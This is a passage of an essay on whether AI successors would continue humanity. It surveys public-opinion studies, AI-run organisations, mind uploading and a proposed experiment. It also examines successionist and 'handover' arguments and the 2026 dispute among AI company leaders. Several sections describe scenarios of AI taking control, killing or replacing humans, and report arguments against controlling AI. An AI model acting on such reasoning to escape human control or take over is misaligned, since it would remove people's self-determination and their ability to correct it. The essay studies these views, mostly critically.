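Most participants given only the basic story seem to have thought mainly about the people who would die. Telling participants that the future would be very good roughly tripled the share of British and American adults who found extinction uniquely bad. Every change to the basic story made a statistically significant difference, with two exceptions. Sterility made no significant difference among Americans, and the very good future made none among people who put preventing existential risk first, most of whom already found extinction uniquely bad.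 The British participants came from Prolific, but the American results were broadly similar.

In every version that killed or sterilised all humans, nothing took humanity's place. Only participants given the version with the very good future read that extinction meant "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Schubert and colleagues attribute the jump between the version with the reminder and the one with the very good future to the quality of that future, but the loss of culture may have caused some of it.

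The two explanations suggest different reactions to an AI successor. If people are mourning the lost culture, they might find extinction less terrible if the successor kept the libraries and continued to compose music. If they are mourning the happy human lives that would never happen, the successor's own good future might not console them. They might even resent it, as a family might resent a stranger who received their grandchildren's inheritance.

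The sterility version is the closest to a peaceful replacement in which humans live out their lives and have no children. Fewer than half of participants in either country found extinction uniquely bad in that version. But they had already ranked extinction as the worst of the three outcomes, so this doesn't mean they would accept it.

The table may leave out the people most likely to accept replacement. In the basic story, 17% of the British sample and 34% of the Oxford students did not rank the outcomes as expected, and the researchers did not ask them the second question. Some may have misread the story, but others may have thought a world without humans was no worse than one in which most people had died. In the first study, more than a fifth of participants did not call extinction bad.

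### How much priority people give to preventing it

People can think human extinction would be terrible without making its prevention their first concern. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, who thought prevention deserved far more resources than it gets but ranked it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became the very highest priority. The paper has also appeared as *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*.

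That 5% can be reconciled with Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Of those surveyed, 35% were only "somewhat" concerned, and it is reasonable to worry about a 5% chance of something so bad. Respondents were also much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself becoming a threat.

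The five studies found that reasoned arguments did little to change how people ranked extinction against other issues. Schubert and colleagues had been more hopeful that reflection might change people's minds, because a fuller description of the future had changed their participants' answers so much. Both could be right, since it may be easier to change which of two catastrophes people think is worse than to change what they want their government to spend money on.

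The newer paper describes human extinction as the end of "humanity's achievements, culture, and future potential". That is a natural description if nothing survives to inherit them. Successionists, who would accept replacement by sufficiently valuable AI, think those things could continue after humans are gone. People's judgements about an extinction that leaves nothing behind can't show whether the public would agree with successionists.

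### Approval and continuity are different questions

All these surveys measure whether people approve of something, fear it or want to prevent it, not whether they think AI would be a continuation of "us". A person could approve of a future run by AI without seeing AI as a continuation of us, or see it as one and still disapprove, as four invented people show.

| | Welcomes an AI civilisation | Objects to it |
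|---|---|---|
| Thinks it would continue humanity | A teacher who thinks of AI as humanity's children and is glad that they will carry on | A historian who sees AI rule as the next chapter of human history, and a tyrannical one |
| Thinks it would not continue humanity | A pessimist who thinks humanity would be over and that something kinder should have its turn | A grandmother who thinks humanity would be over and that nothing could make up for it |

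A poll about approval groups the historian with the grandmother and the teacher with the pessimist. The 59% who reject life under superintelligent AI could all share the historian's objection or all share the grandmother's, and the figure would be the same. Strong guarantees against tyranny might change the historian's mind, but they wouldn't address the grandmother's objection, which has nothing to do with tyranny.

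Some survey questions concern the boundary between humans and AI but don't show where people draw it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025, and 64.4% agreed that AI will make it too difficult to say what is human. They may have been thinking of fake videos and chatbots that pass for people rather than of who belongs to humanity. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* introduces a survey of philosophers with a more direct question, about what they would think if a new species of humans replaced us. But the survey is about whether extinction would be good or permissible, and the successors it describes are still human.

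Most polls also word their questions so that humans and AI are on opposing sides. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, for example, reports that 69% of American adults were concerned about "AI dominating humans". Self-categorisation theory predicts that a question like this will make people think of themselves as humans and of AI as the outgroup. Respondents might be less hostile to an AI described as the work of their own country, or as a student of human history. The polls would still correctly show that people dislike the idea of AI ruling over them, but they may exaggerate how firmly people place AI outside their group.

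Approval and perceived continuity probably affect each other. In the merger studies, people were more willing to accept a change when they thought their group would survive it. The experiments on bands and schools suggest that approval also affects perceived continuity, since people were more likely to say that something had lost its identity when they thought it had changed for the worse. If a pollster asked whether an AI civilisation would still be humanity, some people might say no mainly because they disliked the idea.

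People's answers would also depend on what they thought "an AI-run future" meant. It could mean software that carries out the decisions of an elected parliament, or a civilisation with no humans left.

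## Four AI successors compared

An AI could take over a founder's role in an organisation whose human members stay. An AI could also govern a country, or the world, while humans live on. Digital copies of human minds could take over from the people they were copied from. Finally, AI could remain after humans are gone.

Research on groups and their heirs suggests checking six things for each successor: whether people count it as a member of the group, whether the group's culture passes to it, whether a causal story links it to the group's past, whether it keeps the group's purpose and values, whether it took over by a procedure people recognise, and whether old and new members live side by side for a long time. Nobody has tested these conditions together on an AI successor, so every entry in the table is a prediction.

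| Condition (all predictions) | AI in a founder's role | AI governing living humans | Digital copies of human minds | AI after humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Disputed, but easier for staff who work with it | Humans still belong, but many see their ruler as an outsider | Likely for the copies' families, disputed by others | Unlikely |
| Cultural transmission | Strong, because the staff carry it | Strong, unless AI changes what children learn | Strong, through the copies' memories | Possible, through human writing |
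| Historical link | Strong | Strong if the handover is gradual | Strong | Depends on how humans disappeared |
| Purpose and values | Depends on what the AI does | Depends, and people will disagree | Strong at first | Depends, and no human could correct it |
| Recognised procedure | A board's decision or a members' vote | Exists for countries but not for humanity | Individual consent only | None |
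| Overlap in time | Long | Permanent | Long, if relatives stay human | Ends with the last human |
| **Seen as a continuation?** | Usually | Yes for the people, less so for the government | Opinion splits | Mostly not |
| **Approved of?** | Depends on jobs and results | Mostly not | Opinion splits | Mostly not |

The number of conditions a successor meets doesn't determine whether people would accept it. An AI government meets more of them than an AI that outlives humanity, but most Americans reject both human extinction and living under superintelligent AI. Failing one condition can also outweigh meeting several others, as when a group's members think only its purpose mattered.

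### An AI in the founder's role

A small Japanese party, Path to Rebirth, has come closest to replacing a founder with an AI. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor, launched the party in January 2025 and stepped down as leader that August, after it had contested more than 50 seats and won none. Lau and Asada report in *AI have a dream?* that Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student, won the contest to succeed him. Okumura then announced that the new leader would be an AI with a penguin avatar, and that he would be its assistant.

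The AI's powers would be narrower than the announcement suggested. Japanese law requires a human to represent the party, so Okumura would formally be its leader. According to TRT World, the AI would decide matters such as how to share the party's resources among members but would not direct their political activities. Okumura said he eventually wanted it to make all decisions about running the party, but gave no date for it to start.

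The AI's claim to the leadership came from Okumura, who had won a recognised contest and then passed the role on. Members might accept that, or they might feel that they had chosen a person and been given an AI instead. Lau and Asada quote three academics with reservations about AI in politics, but Okumura is the only party member they quote.

This party is also an unusually easy test. It has no policy platform and lets its members set their own agendas (Jamaica Observer, *Japan political party to install AI leader*, 2025), so an AI leader could hardly betray its principles. Members of a church or a campaign against slavery would have far more principles to check an AI leader against.

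Companies have begun to copy leaders who are still in charge. HR Grapevine (2026) reports that employees of Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive of Uber, practise their presentations on a "Dara AI" before presenting to him. The employees in Bednar and Brown's study imagined what a former boss would say, whereas Uber's employees can ask "Dara AI". Meta has been building a similar copy of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Fortune (2026) describes it as trained on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and views on company strategy, so that staff could talk to it and get feedback.

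These copies could also pass on a company's culture. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) notes that some executives use theirs to talk to new employees about it. But none has succeeded anyone. Khosrowshahi can tell his staff that "Dara AI" is wrong, and they rehearse with it only because he will make the decision. If a founder had died, employees who doubted the copy could not check with the founder.

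In Henley Business School's *Will AI Zuckerberg help employees feel more connected?*, an expert doubts that an avatar can offer the accountability of a real person making real decisions, and warns that staff who know a conversation is simulated may feel less heard. The reaction may also depend on what else is happening in the company. Meta was reportedly planning to cut one job in ten at the time, so employees who disliked the avatar might be reacting to it as a sign of more cuts, even if it imitated Zuckerberg perfectly.

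People may object to an AI successor even if the predecessor consented. A Chinese gaming company made an AI "employee" from a former human resources specialist known as Xiao Yu, who had agreed to it. Ynetnews' *AI ‘worker’ cloned from real employee sparks backlash* reports that critics called it "digital extraction from the bones" and that lawyers raised questions about the use of workers' data. They objected to how the company treated people, not to the copy as an impostor. A founder who willingly left an AI copy in charge could face the same complaint on behalf of the staff.

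Skyfall AI, founded by former Microsoft executives, plans a more ambitious trial. It has staked $1 million on testing whether AI can run a small business without a human chief executive, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Is Coming for CEOs' Jobs Next* (2026). Profits would show whether the AI was competent, but finding out whether it had preserved the business would also require asking the employees and customers.

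In this first case, most people would probably consider the organisation the same, because its members, history and customs would still be there. They would be less likely to think so if the AI changed the organisation's purpose, or if people had belonged mainly because of the founder, as with Florence and the Machine. Staff who had worked with the founder longest would probably be the most doubtful.

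### AI that governs while humans live on

If a country's constitution allowed a handover, the change took decades, and parents kept teaching their children its language and customs, it would meet almost every condition for being seen as the same country. Most people would probably still call it France or Japan, including many who hated the government.

People would be less likely to see the AI as one of them. Albania has appointed an AI minister to fight corruption, but one minister in a human government is far from a handover. Hiroshi Shiratori, a political scientist whom Lau and Asada interviewed, thinks that voters choose a person they can rely on and a party in line with people's feelings, and that AI is "totally apart from that". If he is right, an AI could follow a country's rules and still not seem to represent its people.

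Shiratori also suspects that parties would become very similar if they left every decision to AI. The same could happen to countries, especially if many relied on the same few systems. A nation that made the same choices as its neighbours might lose some of what made it distinct, even if it kept its flag and festivals, and such a loss is one source of collective angst.

An AI government could also depend on whoever supplied the software. In 2024 a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and a parliamentary candidate in Brighton, England, each promised to let a chatbot make decisions for them. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's technology until the company cut off their access. Voters who accepted an AI ruler because they had elected it might change their minds if they learned that a company could alter it or switch it off.

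Humanity would still exist after a handover to AI, but people would dispute whether civilisation was still theirs. Many would probably describe themselves as living in humanity's world under someone else's rule, much as some Chinese subjects of the Qing dynasty saw themselves as living in China under foreign rule. Others, particularly those born after the handover, might see AI rule as an ordinary part of human history.

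### Digital copies of human minds

*Mind uploading* is a hypothetical technology that would copy or transfer a person's mind into a computer. An uploaded mind would be digital, like other AI, but it would remember a human childhood. A population of uploaded minds would meet most of the six conditions better than any other successor that could outlast biological humans.

Evidence about people's attitudes to uploading comes mainly from experiments with a short story. In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one at a time and copy the function of each to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues gave versions of this story to 952 people in four studies and asked questions such as whether the scientist had acted morally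 and whether he should be punished.

In one study, 160 visitors to a Finnish library each read a story in which a scientist's mind was transferred into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The researchers had thought people might be more tolerant of the android or the chimpanzee because these are more like humans, but approval did not differ significantly. In another study, of 221 people, stopping the scientist's heart as well as his brain made no detectable difference, nor did describing how he felt afterwards. The researchers conclude that people object to the transfer itself and not to its destination, but only about 40 people read about each destination in the first study, which is too few to rule out a modest preference.

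Participants' own attitudes mattered more. Those who cared about moral purity, or were easily disgusted by sexual matters, approved less, and keen readers of science fiction approved more. In the last of the four studies, with 303 Finnish students, these three traits together accounted for about 9% of the variation in approval. If familiarity with science fiction makes people more tolerant, attitudes could soften as uploading becomes more familiar. But it may be that people who already like the idea are more likely to read science fiction.

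It is less clear whether readers thought the scientist had died. People who were more anxious about death approved more of uploading, which suggests that they saw it as a way to survive, although this link weakened once the researchers controlled for disgust. The researchers also report that people who condemned suicide approved more of uploading, and conclude that people don't see uploading as suicide. But the paper says that higher scores on its suicide scale mean greater approval of suicide, and higher scorers approved more of uploading. If that description is correct, the result is the reverse of what the researchers report. The link also disappeared once they controlled for moral values, so it is weak evidence either way.

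A later survey, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), found that beliefs about the afterlife matter too. It gave the story to 1,007 people and measured their moral approval on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Belief about life after death | Number of people | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| No afterlife | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| Some form of afterlife | 340 | 3.91 |

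The average approval rating for the whole sample works out at about 4.2, just above the midpoint. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things were less approving, though the correlation was weak (−0.19). The researchers suggest that such people may already expect to leave a legacy and so need a technological one less. They call the analysis exploratory and do not claim to have explained the link.

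Neither paper measured whether readers thought the mind in the computer was still the scientist, or still human. In the story, "he" wakes up there, which implies that he survives. A reader could believe he survived and still condemn what he did, or approve of the experiment while thinking he had died and left a good imitation.

In their story, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues had the scientist's body die so that readers would not imagine two copies of the same mind. If the body had survived, both the man and the mind in the computer could be considered the scientist, much as both John's repaired rowboat and the one built from its old planks could be considered the original. Most people would probably say that the man was the scientist. In the same way, as long as any humans were alive, both they and a civilisation of copies could be considered the continuation of humanity.

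Opinion on uploaded people would probably split. Families that had talked to an uploaded grandmother every week for years might have little doubt that she was still one of them. People who think of humanity as a biological species, or who believe in a soul that no machine can copy, would doubt it. Support would also depend on who was copied. A billion digital minds made from the same thousand people would all remember human lives, but most of the world's languages and ways of life could be missing.

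### AI that remains after humans have gone

An AI that was not a copy of a person would have to inherit humanity in other ways, such as by learning from human writing, working beside humans for centuries, and keeping their music and moral ideas. But people define humanity by species, so they would be unlikely to count the AI as a member. There is also no recognised procedure for making it humanity's heir.

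How humans disappeared would matter for the historical link. If people had gradually chosen to have fewer children while AI took over their work, the change could look like part of one continuous history. If AI had killed everyone in a week, the events would still be causally linked, but few people would call the AI humanity's descendant.

Most people would probably say that humanity had ended, however the change happened, while a minority would see AI as humanity's heir. That minority would likely be larger if the change was slow, voluntary and faithful to human values. People would probably be more willing to see the successor as a memorial to humanity than as humanity itself, just as a museum can preserve a vanished people's culture without continuing that people.

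### Nobody left to recognise the successor

The comparison with founders is weakest in this last case, because full replacement removes the whole community. When Alcoholics Anonymous lost its founders, its members were still there to accept the new assembly, ignore it or leave. Weber thought that even a successor whom the leader had chosen needed the community's recognition. After full replacement, no human could confirm that the successor had kept its promises, or withdraw recognition if it hadn't.

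Humans could recognize an AI successor in advance, as a person names an heir in a will. They might vote to let AI inherit the world and specify what it had to preserve. This would at least give the successor a procedure to cite, and it would distinguish a chosen succession from a conquest.

But a will depends on survivors. Executors carry it out, relatives can challenge it and a judge can remove an heir who forged it. No human could do any of this after replacement. The voters would also be judging a forecast of what AI would become. The successor could change in ways they never considered, as the Qing did when the Qianlong Emperor abandoned his father's argument for Manchu rule. A majority's approval would not help those who voted no. Under a handover they could live on as an opposition, but replacement would end their line along with everyone else's.

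Even if AIs recognised themselves as humanity's heirs, that would not settle whether they are. A large population of AIs could pass Tajfel and Turner's test of group membership by recognising one another, but such recognition is easy to produce. Developers could train AI systems to call themselves human heirs, and their statements would then be no better as evidence than the confession Zeng Jing wrote for the emperor who held him prisoner. Even a sincere claim would not be enough, since several of the churches that came out of Joseph Smith's regard themselves as his true heirs.

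Humans do something similar, however. Americans who were alive in 1900 can't confirm that today's Americans belong to the same nation, and today's Americans decide that for themselves. If that is enough for a nation, it seems unfair to require AI to get approval from people who have died.

Human generations overlap, which strengthens the case for seeing distant descendants as a continuation of their ancestors. People born in 1870 knew and accepted children born in 1900, who accepted children born in 1930, and so on to the present. Each generation had living elders who could have objected. AI could begin a similar chain if humans lived alongside it for generations and came to regard it as their own while remaining free to object. The last humans would then have recognised the AI of their time, and later AI would inherit that recognition as people inherit a nationality. If AI replaced humans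 within only a few years, there would be no such chain.

Uploaded minds would remember being human, so they could judge for themselves whether they continue humanity. But their judgment would convince only people who already accepted them, because anyone who doubted that the copies were human would also doubt their right to decide.

### An experiment to test the predictions

Researchers could test many of these predictions by having people read about an imaginary civilisation, as De Freitas and colleagues did with schools and bands. Each participant would read one story, set three centuries from now, in which AI has inherited the world. The stories would differ in three ways, each with two options, making eight versions.

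| What varies | Versions | Predicted effect on continuity | Predicted effect on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | AI keeps human languages, arts and morals, or drops them | Large | Large |
| Pace | The change takes 200 years, or one year | Moderate | Moderate |
| Choice | Humans choose AI as their successor, or AI takes over without asking | Small | Large |

Participants would then rate two statements from 1 to 7: "This civilisation is a continuation of humanity" and "This would be a good future." Half would see them in the opposite order, because people who have just rated a future as bad may be less willing to call it a continuation of humanity. If choice raised approval ratings much more than continuity ratings, that would suggest people treat the two as separate questions. If the ratings always rose and fell together, people might be using "continuation" as a term of praise.

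The stories would need careful wording, because participants who read that AI seized power might assume that it also dropped human morals. The researchers should therefore ask what participants believed about its values. A ninth story, in which ordinary human descendants inherit the world and keep human values, would show how much less continuity people see in AI successors simply because they are AI. The researchers could also tell some participants that humans are still alive and others that they have died out, to separate views on handing the world to AI from views on AI replacing humanity.

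The number of participants depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose they want an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, a little more than the effect of robots on prejudice in Jackson and colleagues' studies, and will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula is:

people per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² = 15.68 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 175

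The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false positive and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Each comparison needs about 175 people at each level of a factor, such as 175 who read that AI kept human values and 175 who read that it dropped them. The same 350 people can be used to test all three factors, because each person's story also specifies a pace and a type of succession. That puts about 44 people in each of the eight combinations. The uploading study had 40 people per destination, so a difference between two destinations had to be about 0.63 standard deviations to have the same chance of detection.

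More complicated predictions take more people to test. For example, one prediction is that gradual change helps only when AI keeps human values, since a slow loss of everything people care about may be no better than a fast one. To test this, researchers would have to compare the effect of pace in stories where AI keeps human values with its effect in stories where it doesn't. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between those two effects takes four times as many people, or about 1,400.

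Researchers can't learn from stories how people would feel after living with an AI successor for years. To find out, they could follow organisations like Path to Rebirth and ask members, before an AI takes over and again several years later, whether the group is still the same one. They would need to include members who had left.

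## What continuity can and cannot settle in the debate over replacing humanity

Some people who work on AI would not mind if humans permanently gave it control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports hearing people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Teslo considers this view, called AI successionism, uncommon. Many more people there want humans to survive but expect or hope that a benevolent AI will run the world.

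Critics often conflate the two views, although one is about replacement and the other about handover. Some arguments for these views work only if AI would be a continuation of humanity, while others would apply equally well to an AI with no connection to humans.

### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him describing them as "built in our image and likeness, ourselves in more potent form". On this view, being succeeded by AI is no more alarming than being succeeded by our children.

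Moravec's argument depends on continuity because it justifies leaving the world to AI on the grounds that AI is our offspring. This requires both human origin and likeness to humans. Human origin alone is not enough, since humans also made dictionaries and nuclear weapons, and nobody regards those as heirs. The case for calling an AI our offspring would be weak if it shared none of our concerns.

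Even if AIs were truly humanity's "mind children", they would not be entitled to inherit everything. Parents with several children seldom leave their whole estate to the cleverest. Humans already have human children, and *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objects that most people want those children to inherit the future. Comparing AI to a child therefore supports giving AI a share of the future more than it supports replacing humanity.

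The computer scientist Richard Sutton uses the same comparison to argue against controlling AI, since "we don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled". But parents can let a grown son live as he likes and still stop him from forcing his sister out of her home.

### Worthy successors

Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, argues for building a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people should want it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life. In Faggella's words, it would be "above man as man is above rodents". It would not have to resemble us or descend from us, so a sufficiently valuable mind from another planet would qualify.

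Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, which Teslo quotes, calls humanity a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer's main software. Elon Musk has also used this image. A bootloader causes the main software to run, but nobody thinks that the software is a continuation of the bootloader. The comparison therefore gives humans a role in AI's history without implying that AI continues humanity.

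The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes people who want AI to replace us from people who want posthumans that extend us, for instance through mind uploading. The second group needs continuity more than anyone else in the debate, because someone who hopes to live for a thousand years as a digital mind gains nothing if that mind is somebody else.

The case for a worthy successor has roughly four steps:

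1. What matters morally about a being is its capacities, such as consciousness, happiness and reason, and not its species.
2. AI could have these capacities to a greater degree than humans.
3. A future full of such AI could therefore be better than a human one.
4. So it would be acceptable, or good, for AI to replace humans.

Many people who reject the conclusion would accept the first step, at least in part. The second is uncertain because nobody knows whether AI can be conscious. But even if the first three steps are right, the fourth doesn't follow, because AI could exist alongside humans. Humans need very little of what an advanced civilisation could use, as the Earth's share of the Sun's energy shows:

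energy reaching the Earth ÷ energy the Sun gives off = (1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts) ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁶ watts) ≈ 0.00000000045

An AI civilisation that could collect energy anywhere in the solar system could leave the whole Earth to humans and give up less than a billionth of the Sun's output. So a successionist needs a further reason for humans to die out. One might be that humans would use their power to hold AI back, but that is a reason for handover, which takes power away from humans without requiring them to die out.

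### AI as insurance against extinction

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, defend AI successors without wanting anyone to be replaced. They propose preparing humanoid robots that could take over if something else, such as climate change or an incurable virus, were about to wipe humans out.

Lavazza and Vilaça start from the idea that humans collectively have value for their own sake. They add the philosopher Guy Kahane's view that a thing is important to the extent that it contributes to all the value there is. If there is no life elsewhere, everything of value in the universe is on Earth, and human extinction would destroy most of it. They conclude that people should try to pass some of that value on to heirs that are at least conscious or rational.

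The plan would work only against a slow threat, since a nuclear war would leave no time to build many robots. It could also fail if the threat was a hostile AI. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might defeat such an AI, or that the AI might be a "super-successor" that preserved much of what humans had been and done. They compare this AI to Cain, who murdered his brother but had both good and bad descendants.

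Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, finds neither reply convincing. A friendly AI that could stop a hostile one from interfering with the successors could presumably also stop it from killing everyone. In the usual scenarios, the hostile AI is an unconscious tool that pursues a badly specified goal, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly. Such an AI would have few of the qualities that made humanity worth preserving.

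Erler also considers the suggestion that AI successors could be *psychologically continuous* with us, meaning linked to us by a strong enough chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires. If such a chain is all a person needs to survive, and if memories and beliefs don't require consciousness, people could in theory survive human extinction as unconscious machines.

Erler doubts these assumptions and thinks survival of this kind might not be worth having. Few people would choose extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even if they gained encyclopaedic knowledge or became brilliant pianists. Continuity would then be worth little without consciousness, whereas a world of conscious AI systems with our better qualities could be valuable even if none of them was us.

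Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal is insurance in case humanity dies out, so it gives no support to replacing humans who could have survived.

The table shows which of these arguments, and which of the main ones on the other side, depend on continuity.

| Argument | Must AI continue humanity for it to work? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are our children and should inherit | Yes | Humans have other children |
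| AI could be worth more than we are | No | AI and humans could coexist |
| AI could preserve human value after a disaster | Only what is valuable must carry over | Unconscious AI may preserve little of value |
| AI will replace us whatever we do | No | What is inevitable can still be bad |
| Humans should take humanity's side | It decides whether AI is on that side | It may be a prejudice |
| Nobody has the right to end humanity for everyone else | No | It is silent on a unanimous choice |

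### Taking humanity's side

People are seldom neutral about humanity's future. Successionists sometimes call this partiality a prejudice like racism, because it favours some beings for what they are made of. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives "substrate-chauvinism" as one name for this supposed prejudice.

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison between favouring humans and racism. He pointed out that racists usually feel obliged to offer some other reason for their behaviour, such as that the people they despise are lazy or stupid, whereas people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason for rescuing a stranger. Williams also imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who concluded that our part of the universe would never improve until humans were gone. He thought "Which side are you on?" would be a fair question to ask a human who agreed to help them.

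Williams thought humans could matter to one another without mattering to the universe, so his argument, unlike Lavazza and Vilaça's, doesn't depend on whether there is life elsewhere. But loyalty to one's own side, which his argument relies on, has excused many crimes. While it could justify refusing to give the world to AI, it could hardly justify torturing an AI that could suffer.

Another philosopher, Samuel Scheffler, argues that people depend on humanity's future more than they realise. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but everyone else will die 30 days after they do. Scheffler expects that many people would lose interest in what they were doing, even though their own lives would be no shorter. A scientist would see little point in searching for a cancer treatment that was decades away.

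An AI successor would keep some of these projects worthwhile but not others. A mathematician could hope that AI would build on her theorem. The cancer researcher could not hope for the same, because an AI has no tumours to treat. An AI successor would not help parents who were saving for their grandchildren either. So how much comfort it could give people might depend on what they were working towards.

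Some opponents of successionism argue that humans could still become much wiser and more intelligent. A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* replies that this can't be the main objection, because most people would not want their descendants to dwindle while AI prospered even if someone proved that humans had reached their limit. If that is right, people care about humanity itself and not only about what it might achieve.

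This kind of loyalty makes continuity matter, but it doesn't determine who belongs to the group. Someone who is loyal to humanity and sees AI as its next generation could be loyal to AI too. The experiments with robot teammates and group labels suggest that people's sense of who is on their side can shift with the situation, so an appeal to loyalty could be used to argue for or against replacing humanity.

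### Why successionist ideas may spread

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, examines why people might come to believe successionism and sets aside whether it is true. Kulveit starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Many AI developers know the arguments that AI could be disastrous, but they are helping to build it and want to think of themselves as good people. They may also dread extinction, feel sad that their skills will become obsolete, and want to be on the winning side of history.

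A belief that relieves this discomfort has an advantage over one that doesn't. Under successionism, developers are heroes and the future will be good. Kulveit expects people to assemble it from already popular ideas, such as guilt about how humans have treated animals, the campaign against racism, and faith in progress. Other beliefs can also bring relief, such as "it's better if the good guys build it first", and Kulveit considers these more common.

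If Kulveit is right, successionism should be more popular among AI developers than among similar engineers in other industries, and should grow as AI becomes more powerful. No survey seems to have tested this. The nearest evidence is an estimate by Teslo, summarised in Parekh's *AI: ‘Handoverism’* (2026). Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety outside the big companies hold some version of the view that AI should or will take charge, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. But the estimate is about handover, not successionism, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. The pattern could also arise because people who already like the idea look for jobs at AI companies, or because those who work with the most advanced systems understand them better.

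Another commenter doubts that successionists feel the discomfort. They may assume that progress is good and never think seriously about what could go wrong. Researchers could test this by following people who start work at AI companies and measuring their distress before any become successionists.

Another criticism is that much the same explanation could apply to belief in AI safety. People who warn about AI can also see themselves as heroes, and they have friends and employers who agree with them. Kulveit accepts that warnings of doom should be examined in the same way. Explaining why people find a belief attractive doesn't refute it, since people can hold a true belief for a comforting reason.

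The explanation for a belief does affect how strongly its popularity supports it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of developers would become successionists if the view were true and 2% if it were false. A developer would then be five times as likely to believe it if it were true. If comfort alone attracts another 10% in either case, the figures become 20% and 12%, and the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1. The number of believers is then weak evidence, and the view has to be judged on its arguments.

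Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, and argues this separately in an appendix. One argument is that its defenders switch between a cautious claim and a bold one. The cautious claim is that some kind of succession might one day be good, perhaps after humanity has become much wiser and thought it over. The bold claim is that whatever succession happens if nobody prevents it will be good. Evidence for the cautious claim gives almost no support to the bold one.

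### The dispute over handover

The argument about handover became public in October 2026, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard attacking what he called a "silent consensus" in the AI industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that people in the industry agree only that AI will take over from humans as the driving force in society, not that it should. Ball said he despised this consensus. In November he published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, which states that the views are his own.

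The essayist Scott Alexander defended a version of handover in *Against Against Handover*, also in October. According to Parekh, Alexander distinguishes successionism, the view that AI should rule even at humans' expense, from "handoverism", in which humans put their own interests first but may serve them best by putting trustworthy AI in control. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

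The most extreme of the five possible arrangements Alexander describes is called "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned with their goals, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and when the rest of humanity would get to consent. Alexander's condition is that "we" are satisfied, but in practice "we" could be a few hundred employees of one company.

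Handover and replacement are different, but this kind of handover could lead to replacement. An AI that is free to choose humanity's direction could choose a future without humans. Alexander relies on the AI's good values to prevent that, since by then nobody could stop it.

The dispute reached the heads of the companies on 25 November. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

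Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that society should not give up self-determination or democratic legitimacy to become safer or more efficient. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

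Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Being Against Handoverism* that the reply matches Amodei's other public statements. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

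The AI companies now largely say they oppose a handover to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, also spoke against one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz complains that the companies reject a handover without having a workable alternative. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

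Supporters of handover often compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that once cars drive more safely than people, it is irrational to insist on driving. The comparison works for tasks with an agreed measure of success, such as the number of crashes. But a passenger still chooses where to go. Governing a country includes choosing its goals, and a safety record cannot settle citizens' disagreements about them.

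Continuity can't settle this dispute either. Colonised nations complained of foreign rule precisely because they were still nations. Likewise, even if humanity would "still be humanity" under AI, the complaint about self-determination would remain.
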